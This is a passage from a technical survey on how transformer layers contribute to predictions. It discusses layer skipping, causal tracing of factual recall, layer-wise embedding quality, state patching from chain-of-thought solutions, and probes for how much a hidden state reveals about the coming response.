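A layer might shape the prediction at its own position, or it might compute information for later positions to use. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, separated these two effects, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B and with ten school maths problems.

They ran each problem normally, then again with one layer skipped, and measured how much each later layer's update changed. If u_l is the normal update from layer l and u′_l is its update after the skip, the effect is

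‖u_l − u′_l‖ / ‖u_l‖.

A value of 0 means that layer l's update did not change, and a value of 1 means that the change was as large as the original update. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value across positions and problems to avoid missing a layer that matters only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the lower half strongly affected the layers above it. Skipping one in the upper half barely affected later layers, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping a lower one. The upper layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction directly, without relying much on what the layers just before them added.

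For the second measurement, they skipped a layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later positions. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the upper half had almost no effect on those positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The architecture guarantees only that the last layer's output can't affect later positions. The logit lens also starts to agree more with the final output about halfway up.

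Updates also shrink around the middle layers, relative to the state they are added to, and grow again in the last few layers. Lombardo and colleagues found that late updates are up to ten times larger, which is consistent with this pattern because they measured absolute size, and the residual stream also grows with depth.

The contrast between the two halves was weaker in the Qwen 3 models. Qwen 3 32B also differed in its lower layers, which made little use of one another's results from earlier positions. The model began to integrate results across positions only around layer 40, where many of the lower layers' results suddenly became important.

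### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in successive steps within one pass, longer problems should depend on later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing the hidden state at one token with an average state, layer by layer, to find the depth at which the rest of the computation no longer depended on that token. In a simple arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and the tokens for later steps did not stay important to deeper layers than those for earlier steps.

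They also calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later positions. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question.

This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic example from Claude Opus 4.5, where each intermediate result affected the output at a different depth. The conflict may be partly because those results appeared at the last position of the prompt, while the depth score counts only effects on later positions. But the first skipping experiment included effects at the same position and still showed little dependence among Llama's upper layers. The models may differ, so the evidence from Llama doesn't justify a general claim that language models never chain steps in their upper layers.

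### Tracing a fact from the Space Needle to Seattle

Deletion averages over everything a layer does. Patching can follow one fact, and the position turns out to matter as much as the depth. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs:

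1. Run the model on the prompt and save every hidden state.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved state, and see how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

For a similar prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy one.

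Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring states in the last layers at the last token of the prompt also recovered some of the probability, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from that position.

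Meng and colleagues then restored the two kinds of update separately. At the subject's last token, feed-forward updates recovered up to 6.6 points and attention updates 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the last position.

The exact layer numbers call for some caution because a peak at one layer may reflect the combined effect of its neighbours. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* notes that such experiments usually restore several adjacent layers at once, ten in one of its examples.

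Because of causal masking, the state at the end of "Space Needle" can't depend on later words, so it would be the same if the prompt went on to ask who designed the tower. The model must therefore recall a set of facts there rather than the answer to a particular question, and the rest of the prompt selects one of them.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found signs that GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J gather information about a subject at the last token of its name. When they applied the logit lens to that token, nearly half of the top 50 tokens in the upper layers were words associated with the subject in Wikipedia. For the American football player Joe Montana, they included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

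To find out when the last position receives this information, Geva and colleagues blocked its attention to chosen earlier positions, nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the right answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which specify the fact requested about the subject, cut it by 35 to 45% in earlier layers. Information about the question thus reaches the last position first, and attention then extracts the matching fact from the subject's state. They observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

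Later studies agree more on where the important sites are than on which components matter there. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, but also a strong effect from early attention at the subject's last token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the same two sites in two ordinary models and in two that fill in blanked-out tokens using text from both sides. Feed-forward parts dominate the early site in all four. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early attention contributes more than the feed-forward parts at that site in Qwen-based models, and argues that the original method doesn't suppress attention enough to measure its contribution.

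For this kind of prompt, there is no single depth at which the prediction forms. In its lower and middle layers, the model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle, at a position where it is still predicting the word after the tower's name. The request for a location reaches the end of the prompt separately. "Seattle" becomes a candidate for the next token only when attention combines the recalled fact with the request, and the remaining layers can still change its probability. A lens applied only to the last position would miss the recall and could detect the prediction no earlier than this attention step.

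### When the last layers favour a wrong answer

The last layers can also move the output away from the right answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models usually answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

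Yet linear probes predicted the count from the hidden state at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words not in the probes' training data. This held whether or not the model answered correctly.

Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, and tracked the probability of its wrong answer minus that of the right one. This gap widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer accounted for about 4 percentage points, and the attention and feed-forward parts of the last layer for about 9 and 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost the whole effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward part. (For Qwen, the paper also puts the last layer's total effect at about 30%, which doesn't match the sum of its parts.)

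They interpret this as late suppression of a correct answer that the model had already computed, but the lens evidence is too weak to establish this. The gap also widens if a layer raises the wrong answer without lowering the right one. And if the lens assigns almost no probability to any digit in earlier layers, the gap starts close to zero and has to grow as the distribution narrows, even if no earlier layer favoured the right count.

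Patching gives some independent support, since restoring the normal output of one attention head in Qwen's last layer made the model favour the right answer less. The probes also point to an earlier problem. Their accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information about the count apparently never reached that token in a form the probes could read. The results fit better with late layers strengthening a default answer, such as 1, than with late layers erasing an answer the model had already reached.

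### Stopping before the last layer

Stopping a model once its prediction has settled is called early exit. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues used a simple early-exit rule that saved 20% of computation on average. This is near the top of the 7 to 24% range of savings that Hu's settling depths imply for other models.

Permanently removing layers can save more, but how much it harms performance depends on the task. According to Csordás and colleagues, Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers without significantly affecting its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but doing so did significantly affect its performance on maths. A model only has to rank the right option above the others to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, so it can keep its score despite considerable damage to the rest of the distribution.

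Small changes add up when a model writes more than one token. The best agreement with the full model that Lad and colleagues report for their single-layer changes is 95% of tokens. If disagreements are independent, a shortened model with that rate has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of matching the full model on 20 tokens in a row. At 72% agreement, the chance is about 0.1%. A continuation that differs from the full model's is not necessarily worse.

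Early exit also causes a problem for later tokens. Attention in the upper layers uses the states of earlier positions, and a position that stopped at layer 20 has no states above that layer. The system must either compute the missing states or substitute something for them, such as a copy of the last state it computed. The skipping experiments on Llama 3.1 70B suggest that a substitute in the upper half might do little harm to later tokens, but those experiments skipped one layer at a time, while an early exit skips all the remaining layers at once.

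## Semantic content measured layer by layer

Removing layers shows which ones a prediction depends on, but not where a text's meaning is easiest to read. Builders of search engines need to know the latter. They want a vector for each passage that lies close to the vectors of the questions it answers, and they can take it from any layer of a language model. Researchers call a vector that stands for a whole text an embedding of that text. (The embedding matrix at the bottom of the model holds vectors for single tokens only.)

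In models trained only to predict the next token, an earlier layer usually gives better text embeddings than the last layer, which suggests that the final state is not the richest summary of a text. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

### Probes and embedding benchmarks

A linear probe for semantic content tests for a property that researchers chose in advance, such as a review's sentiment or a news story's topic. Embedding benchmarks test more broadly whether texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Most of the studies below use the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which includes both kinds of test. Its classification tasks involve training a small classifier on the embeddings, which amounts to probing. Its retrieval and sentence-similarity tasks compare the vectors directly, usually by their cosine, without any training.

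A model has a hidden state for every token, so researchers have to reduce these to one vector per text, either by averaging over the tokens or by taking the last token's state. Because of causal masking, only the last token's state can depend on the whole text. Averaging the final-layer states mixes vectors that the model uses for many different next-token predictions.

A linear probe can't detect a property that only a non-linear decoder can extract, or one that nobody has labelled. Cosine similarity can miss even a property that a linear probe detects perfectly. Suppose each review's vector is (10, 1) if the review is positive and (10, −1) if it is negative. The cosine similarity between a positive and a negative review is then 99/101, or about 0.98, yet a linear probe can separate them by the sign of the second number.

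Cosine similarity can also be high because sentences share words rather than meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested for this with sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but means something else. An invented example is "a black dog chases a white cat", "a white cat runs from a black dog" and "a white dog chases a black cat". A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. When the distractors changed only attributes or relations, failures remained common even in the upper layers. Embedding models also performed poorly on these sets, although they were almost perfect on an easier set in which the distractor mainly changed a name. A good benchmark score is therefore weaker evidence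 that a model captures meaning than it appears to be.

### How far the last layer trails

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) scored every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, on 32 MTEB tasks covering classification, clustering and reranking. Mamba passes a running state from token to token instead of using attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. Using the best layer instead of the last raised scores by an average of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

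The upper end of that range doesn't seem typical. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), gave average scores on 32 MTEB tasks for three models, including LLM2Vec, a language model retrained to produce embeddings.

| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7% | 66.8% | 2.1 |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% | 3.5 |
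| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% | 4.0 |

Even these gaps slightly overstate the intermediate layers' advantage. If researchers pick the best layer after seeing the scores, the gap can never be negative, and with dozens of layers to choose from, one will often beat the last layer by chance.

Comparing the last layer with one fixed depth reduces this problem. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* for nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They averaged each text's hidden states and trained linear classifiers on 24 MTEB tasks in 31 languages. Classifiers using states from 60% of the depth scored between 1.1 points lower than those using h_L, in the smallest Llama, and 1.3 points higher, in the largest Llama. They scored about half a point higher on average over the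 nine models, so the last layer is only slightly worse than this earlier depth for properties that a linear classifier can learn.

A vector taken from inside the layer gave a larger gain. The model normalises the residual stream just before the feed-forward part, and classifiers trained on that normalised vector at 60% depth beat those trained on h_L by 2.0 to 3.5 points, with an average of 2.4. This vector differs from the layer's output only by the normalisation and one feed-forward update, so most of the gain came from putting nearly the same content into a different form. One possible reason is that normalisation makes the tokens' vectors similar in length, which stops a few very long ones from dominating their average.

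### Compression as an explanation

Skean and colleagues explain the strength of the middle layers by compression. They collect the hidden states of a prompt's tokens in a matrix Z, with one row per token, and find the eigenvalues λ_i of ZZᵀ. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p_i, and the prompt entropy is

S = −Σ p_i log p_i.

The entropy is low when the states lie mostly along a few directions. In Pythia, it dips sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues take this to mean that these layers discard noise and keep relevant information, while the last layer becomes too specialised to the training objective.

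They attribute the dip to training on next-step prediction. BERT, which sees the whole text at once, shows little of it. An image model that predicts the next patch has both the dip and its best accuracy at mid-depth, whereas four image models with other training objectives keep improving up to their last layers.

Several results fit this account poorly. Mamba's entropy is much flatter than Pythia's, yet Mamba has the largest gap between its last and best layers in the table above, though the two measurements used Mamba models of different sizes. Odonnat and colleagues found that middle layers of image models sometimes beat the last one even when the model wasn't trained to predict the next patch, for example when DINOv3 classified rough drawings. Choosing another layer or component tended to help more when the new images differed more from ordinary photographs. This suggests that a last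 layer can be too specialised for reasons unrelated to predicting what comes next.

Low entropy also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has discarded anything. If ten tokens have states of length 1 at right angles to one another, the entropy is log 10, or about 2.3. Making one state ten times as long lowers the entropy to about 0.47, although all ten states still point in the same directions as before.

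### A dip at mid-depth

Rizwan and colleagues found the same fall in entropy in newer models, but not the strong middle-layer performance expected to accompany it. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, and two embedding models. On classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, scores rose through the lower layers, fell or stalled around the middle, and recovered towards the top. They usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. Clustering and reranking scores showed no such dip.

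They also trained linear probes to identify the current token from its hidden state. Accuracy was very high in the lowest layers, fell to its lowest point around the middle, then partly recovered before declining again near the output. These probes identify the word but not its sense, since recognising "bank" doesn't settle whether the text is about money or a river. Even so, simple decoders recovered both wording and meaning poorly at mid-depth, which rules out a steady shift from wording to meaning across the layers.

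One of the embedding models lets every token attend to the whole text. Its scores dipped similarly although its entropy stayed roughly constant, so Rizwan and colleagues concluded that changes in entropy can't fully explain the dip.

This seems to conflict with the results of Odonnat and colleagues, who got their best classification scores at 50 to 70% of the depth in models from some of the same families. Differences in averaging may explain part of the conflict. Odonnat and colleagues leave out special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, while the formula Rizwan and colleagues give averages over every token in the input. If a special token has a very long state vector at mid-depth, it dominates the average and also lowers the entropy. Neither paper tests this explanation, so the ranking of the layers below the last by semantic content is still uncertain, and the evidence is too weak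 to conclude that meaning peaks in the middle.

### Attention values as embeddings

A hidden state isn't the only vector available at a given depth. What an attention head fetches from an earlier position is a value vector, the normalised hidden state there multiplied by a learned matrix W_V:

v = W_V norm(h_(l−1)).

*LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that value vectors capture a sentence's meaning better than hidden states do. The paper points out that the final hidden state has to separate the right next token from the wrong ones, and that texts on different subjects can need the same next token. One example text ends with a chief executive saying "the deal was", and another ends with a surgeon saying "the procedure was". Both could continue with "done", "complete" or "successful", so their final states may lie close together.

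They tested the two kinds of vector in several ways. Probes that had to predict the next token were 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on hidden states than on values. Another test split long documents in two and asked which second half belonged to a given first half. Here the hidden states did better only in the lowest layers, while the values improved steadily with depth. Then came 14 MTEB tasks, without any retraining of the models:

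| Embedding | Llama-2 7B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, last token | 33.0 | 23.9 |
| Last layer, weighted average over tokens | 40.5 | 28.0 |
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and selected layers | 33.1 | 32.9 |
| Values, averaged over the same tokens and layers | 52.2 | 51.6 |

Zhang and colleagues selected layers 20 to 27 of 32 in Llama-2 and five of the upper layers in Qwen-3 because the values did well there, which may put the hidden states at a disadvantage. But averaging the hidden states over all layers, or over the upper half, scored no better. In Llama-2, the last layer beat the selected layers, though with a different way of weighting the tokens.

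The gap of almost 20 points can't come from extra content in the value vectors, because by the formula above, each one is a function of the hidden state that enters the layer. The same is true after averaging over tokens, since the average value vector is W_V times the average normalised state. The advantage has to come from the normalisation and from the directions that W_V enlarges or removes.

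Results on individual tasks support this. On SciFact, a retrieval task that compares vectors directly, Llama-2's hidden states from the selected layers scored 0.3 out of 100 and its values scored 54.6. On an emotion-recognition task, where a classifier can learn which directions to use, the hidden states scored 38.9 and the values 39.9. The difference was larger on Banking77, another classification task, at 66.5 against 76.2. The near-zero SciFact score therefore shows that cosine is a poor way to compare these hidden states, not that they contain nothing about the documents' subjects.

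The architecture suggests why value vectors should work well for comparing meaning. Later positions receive a token's value vectors through attention, so losses on later tokens shape what those vectors convey, but those losses send no gradient through the token's final hidden state.

### Contrastive training turns the result around

Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary language-model training already has the form of a contrastive loss, one that pulls matching vectors together and pushes others apart. With s for the normalised final state and w_x for the row of W_U that belongs to the correct next token, the loss is

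ℓ = −log [exp(s · w_x) / Σ_v exp(s · w_v)],

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Training pulls s towards the row of the correct token and away from the others. No term compares the final states of two texts.

Contrastive fine-tuning adds such a comparison. It takes pairs of matching texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and replaces the rows of W_U with the embeddings of other texts:

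ℓ = −log [exp(sim(q, k⁺)/τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(q, k)/τ)].

Here q is the embedding of one text, k⁺ is the embedding of its match, and k ranges over the embeddings of the match and a set of non-matching texts. The function sim is a similarity measure such as cosine, and τ is a small constant. With τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.8 to the match and 0.6 to a single non-match gives a loss of about 0.13. If training changes these similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.0003. When q and k come from the last layer, the gradient acts directly on the final states, and training improves the cosine similarity between them.

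After training of this kind, the last layer does better than the values. Zhang and colleagues took three embedding models trained on their last layers and compared the usual embedding with one made from the same model's values:

| Model | Last layer | Values |
|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec (Llama-2) | 66.1 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 68.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.0 | 70.9 |

In slides on this work, Zhang and colleagues stress that the values of the 8B model have only 1,024 dimensions, against 4,096 in its last layer. That is a fair caveat for this model, but it doesn't explain the reversal, because the last layer still leads by about two points in the other two models, where both embeddings have the same number of dimensions.

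They also fine-tuned two models on about a million examples, applying the loss either to an average of last-layer states or to the values. In Llama-2, the last layer scored 61.3 and the values 62.1, compared with 61.4 and 60.8 in Qwen-3. Fine-tuning thus removed nearly all of the large gap that had existed between the last layer and the values.

Fine-tuning on a classification task can have a similar effect. Odonnat and colleagues probed an image model on pictures unlike those in its training data, and accuracy peaked in the middle layers. After they fine-tuned the model on such pictures, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. The last layer can evidently provide good embeddings for a task the model has been trained on.

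Even after contrastive training, the LLM2Vec version in the 2024 comparison scored 2.1 points higher at its best layer than at its last. Fine-tuning also changes the lower layers, so a good score afterwards doesn't show that the original final state held the same information in another form.

### Transplanting states from a written solution

Embedding scores measure what a decoder can read. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) used patching instead, and its results appear at first to favour the last layer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were given 1,319 school maths problems. They solved 84.6% and 89.2% of them, respectively, when told to reason step by step, but 8.7% and 19.8% when told to give only the final number.

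The researchers then took the hidden state of one token in the step-by-step solution and patched it into the answer-only run for the same problem, replacing the state at the last position of the prompt in the same layer. The model then generated its answer. For more than 99% of problems, at least one such patch produced the right answer. The search was very generous, though, because the patch could come from any token of the written solution, at about half of the layers.

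The average success rate of single patches gives a better comparison between layers. In Llama, it peaked at 32.7% at layer 17 of 32 and averaged 30.0% over the late layers. In Qwen, it peaked at 35.3% at the last layer.

A final state affects the rest of an answer only through the next token. A successful patch at the last layer therefore transfers only the choice of the answer's first token, even if the state contains more information.

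One example, a problem about the profit from renovating a house, shows how a single token can be enough. Patching in a state from Llama's last layer, recorded under the token "increases", produced an output that starts with "increases the value of the house" and reaches the correct answer of $70,000. The state didn't have to contain that sum. An answer that starts with a verb can't be a bare number, so the model did some of the reasoning it had been told to skip.

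The overall figures for Llama support the same conclusion. Outputs with a full written solution were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for outputs with only a final answer. States from verbs led to a full solution in 30.4% of patches, while states from different kinds of numbers led to only a final answer in 69 to 81% of patches. States from the first quarter of the written solution also worked better than those from the last quarter (33.6% versus 22.0%). If the patches mainly carried results the model had already worked out, one would expect the later states to do better.

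Mehrafarin and colleagues read their findings as evidence that single hidden states contain enough information to solve the problem. As a control, they replaced the states behind successful Llama patches with random vectors of the same length, and only 20.7% of those patches still worked. So the content of the state matters, but at the last layer that content might be only a suitable first word. A patch at layer 17 can do more, because the layers above can pass its content on to later positions. Testing whether it does would require a comparison with a run in which the model receives the same first token and no patch.

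### When the next word has to express the meaning

A method called PromptEOL can improve an embedding without training the model or changing the layer. It inserts the sentence into a template that says the sentence "means in one word", followed by an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be a one-word summary of the sentence. The hidden state of the last token is then used as the embedding. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the template raised the average score of the last token's final state from 33.0 to 43.6 for Llama-2 and from 23.9 to 41.8 for Qwen-3. On the three sentence-similarity tasks, Llama-2 averaged 76.3 with the template, compared with 66.8 with attention values.

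This is what one would expect if the final state holds meaning in a form suited to choosing the next token. The Jacobian lens shows a similar change in Claude, from abstract words in the middle layers to the next token near the top. The final state summarizes a sentence well when the next token depends on the whole sentence, but two unrelated sentences can have similar vectors if the next token for both is "done".

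Linear classifiers recover almost as much meaning from the last layer as from the middle layers of the same models, and cosine similarity understates what the last layer holds. Most of this evidence, however, comes from averaging the final states of all the tokens in a text. There is less evidence about the single final state at the last position, and it is more mixed. With Llama-2, a classifier given only that vector scored 68.7 on Banking77, slightly above the 66.5 for hidden states averaged over tokens and selected layers, but only 29.9 against 38.9 at recognising emotions. One final state can carry a good deal of a text's meaning, but how much of it a simple decoder can recover depends on the property being decoded and on what is needed to predict the next token.

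## How much of the continuation one hidden state reveals

A hidden state may reveal something about text the model has yet to write, as well as the meaning of the text so far. It may contain enough information to predict the next few tokens, or it may hold coarse facts about the response, such as its approximate length. The strongest claim is that it encodes the whole continuation, word for word. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others, since a state could indicate that an answer will be about 200 tokens long without determining any of its words.

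When tokens are sampled at random, a hidden state cannot literally contain the continuation word for word. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of the next 50 steps. The chance of sampling it every time is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Two runs of the same prompt produce the same state at the prompt's last position, but the answers will almost certainly differ. A state can therefore encode at most a probability distribution over continuations, as a belief state does.

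If the system always picks the most likely token, the whole answer can in principle be recovered from any state that identifies the prompt, but only experiments can show how much of it a practical decoder can extract.

### Decoding the next few tokens

After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the language model GPT-J-6B continues with "New York City". The state at "in" has to yield "New". Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how well one can also predict "York" and "City" from that state. They compared four decoders:

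- A linear model maps the state to a prediction of the final state at a later position, and GPT-J's own readout turns the result into a token.
- A direct linear model maps the state straight to logits for all 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary.
- The fixed-prompt method patches the state into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", at the same layer, and lets GPT-J continue.
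- The learned-prompt method also patches the state, but replaces the words of the prompt with ten vectors, trained separately for each layer to make GPT-J reproduce its original predictions.

The test used 1,000 positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, all from the Pile, a large collection of text. The table shows the percentage of positions where each decoder's top token matched GPT-J's, measured at the decoder's best layer.

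| Decoder | Next token | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear, through the final state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear, direct | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

The linear models get less accurate with distance, but the prompt methods don't, and the fixed prompt even improves. This is because the patched run also receives the tokens between the patched position and the token being predicted. To predict "City", for example, it receives "New York", which makes "City" easy to guess even if the state contributes nothing. So the learned prompt's 46.9% doesn't measure how much the original state reveals about the fourth token.

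Pal and colleagues also report a baseline for the second token, a bigram table built from 900,000 documents that was 20.1% accurate. The linear models beat this baseline by 7 to 9 points, and the learned prompt beat it by 28. A stricter baseline for the learned prompt would supply the same intervening tokens without a patched state. The learned prompt's accuracy also rose with the model's confidence, from 26% at confidence below 30% to 95% at confidence above 90%. The method therefore predicts later tokens best where the text is most predictable. Multi-token names were no easier to predict than other text.

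Later tokens were easier to decode from a layer before the last. With the learned prompt, accuracy on the second token peaked at layer 14 of 28, while accuracy on the next token peaked at the last layer. The architecture explains part of this difference, because a state patched in after the last layer can affect only the next token. In one example, the learned prompt decoded the state at "from" in "Marty McFly from" as "Back to the Future" at layer 25, but as "Back future." at layer 28.

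The linear models don't have this limitation, and their best accuracy on the second token at any layer was 29.2%. Their accuracy from the final state was therefore no higher than that, even though the test included only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly.

The learned prompt's higher score at layer 14 may come partly from the 14 layers of GPT-J that process the state after it is patched, since they may compute a later token that the state doesn't yet contain in readable form. The experiment also covered only one model, and no more than four tokens ahead.

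### Preparation or by-product

Even if a decoder can read a later token from a state, the model may not have computed anything specifically to help predict that token. For example, a state that represents New York helps predict "New" and also happens to help predict "York". Wu and colleagues would count this as breadcrumbs, not as pre-caching for "York". Their myopic training removes the incentive to pre-cache by making attention use copies of the earlier states that pass no gradient back.

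In the sine task, the ordinary transformer pre-cached values even when later positions rarely needed them. With the switch on only 1% of the time, the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given value is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The ordinary model still reached a normalised error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic one.

In natural language, the benefit was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million short text sequences. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use any earlier position had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got about 94% of the reduction in loss that the ordinary model got from context. The myopic model did better than the ordinary model at the beginning of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but fell behind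 as the text grew longer.

They also measured how much preparing for later tokens raises the ordinary model's next-token loss. They trained another model that took its earlier states from the ordinary model and only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

Pre-caching became more important with scale. In Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. However, Wu and colleagues started from ordinary pretrained models and trained them further on 10 million short sequences. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the difficulty of unlearning pre-caching in a short time, which could be greater for larger models.

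### How long the answer will be

A response's length is a single number, so a state can hold an estimate of it without encoding any of the text. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict response length in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe's input was the states from all layers at one position, joined into one vector.

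At the last position of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe beat a baseline that always guesses the median length. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, the average error was 42.3 tokens for the probe and 58.7 for the baseline. On natural-language datasets across the three models, the probe's error was between 57% and 88% of the baseline's. (These figures leave out answers that hit a limit of 1,024 tokens, which for Llama included about a third of the answers on one dataset of long reasoning problems.)

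Some of this information is available from the text of the prompt. A regression using only the prompt's length and words had an error of 50.5 on the maths problems, achieving about half of the probe's improvement over the baseline.

Sampling also limits how well any such probe can do. Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each maths problem ten more times and compared each answer's length with the median of the other nine. The average difference was 34.8 tokens, so even a predictor that gave the typical length for every prompt would make errors of about that size. The probe closed 69% of the gap between the baseline's error and this figure. It estimates the typical length of an answer to the prompt and can't predict how far a particular sampled answer will differ from it.

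The estimate changes as the model writes. A second kind of probe used the states at each position in the answer to predict how many tokens were left. On the maths problems, its average error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for counting down from the estimate made at the end of the prompt. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" to retract something, the probe's estimate rose by 73 tokens on average, while it fell slightly at comparable positions. The model's state may encode that more work is coming, or the probe may have learned to output a high number for any "Wait", a possibility Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge.

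To compare depths, they trained a separate probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B. The error was high in the early layers, fell through the middle third and stayed flat at around 80 tokens in the upper third. The last layers therefore keep the estimate but don't improve it much. No single layer did as well as all layers together.

The final state may retain the estimate of remaining length because that length is related to the next token. A model that is about to finish tends to write different words from one that has just begun. The estimate may also remain only because no layer removes it. The probe results don't distinguish between these explanations.

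Merzouk and colleagues then tested whether the probe's direction affects the output. They added it to Llama's residual stream at every position in layer 24 of 32. Depending on the strength and sign of the addition, the average length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without it. At layers 8 and 16, stronger additions often damaged the text or kept the model generating up to the length limit. The experiment didn't compare the probe's direction with a random one, and it doesn't show that the model uses the estimate when it generates text normally.

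### Six facts about the response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for a wider range of information in the states at the end of the prompt. They trained small non-linear probes to predict six facts about the coming response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- the animal that would appear in a story
- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
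- whether its answer to a hard question would be right
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The tasks were set up so that the first token of the response would not reveal the fact. The models always output the most likely token, so each prompt had a single response to predict.

The probes did better than chance on all six tasks, in four instruction-tuned models and their base versions. Within each model family, the probes did better on larger models for the tasks tested across sizes, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

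The best layer for prediction depended on what was being predicted. Length and reasoning steps were easiest to predict from the middle layers and somewhat harder from the last ones. The story's animal and the chosen option were easiest to predict from later layers, and correctness was about equally easy to predict from all layers except the first few. Merzouk and colleagues found that the error in predicting length stayed flat across the upper layers instead of rising, but they tested a different model with linear probes.

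Dong and colleagues count any prediction clearly above chance as evidence of "response planning", which is a low standard. Hard maths problems need more steps than easy ones, so a state that represents a problem's difficulty would let a probe predict the number of steps, even if the model had worked out nothing about the solution. Difficulty would also help a probe predict whether the answer will be right. The probes often worked on a second dataset for the same task, with lower accuracy, so they didn't just learn quirks of one dataset, but difficulty could carry over between datasets too. Comparing the probes with predictions from the prompt's wording, as in the comparison for length, would be more informative than comparing them with chance.

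Dong and colleagues also applied the probes for the story's animal and for correctness at later points in the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and returns to the overall result as the context makes it clearer. The dip might also come from the probes, which were trained on states at the end of the prompt. States in the middle of a story may hold the same information in a different form.

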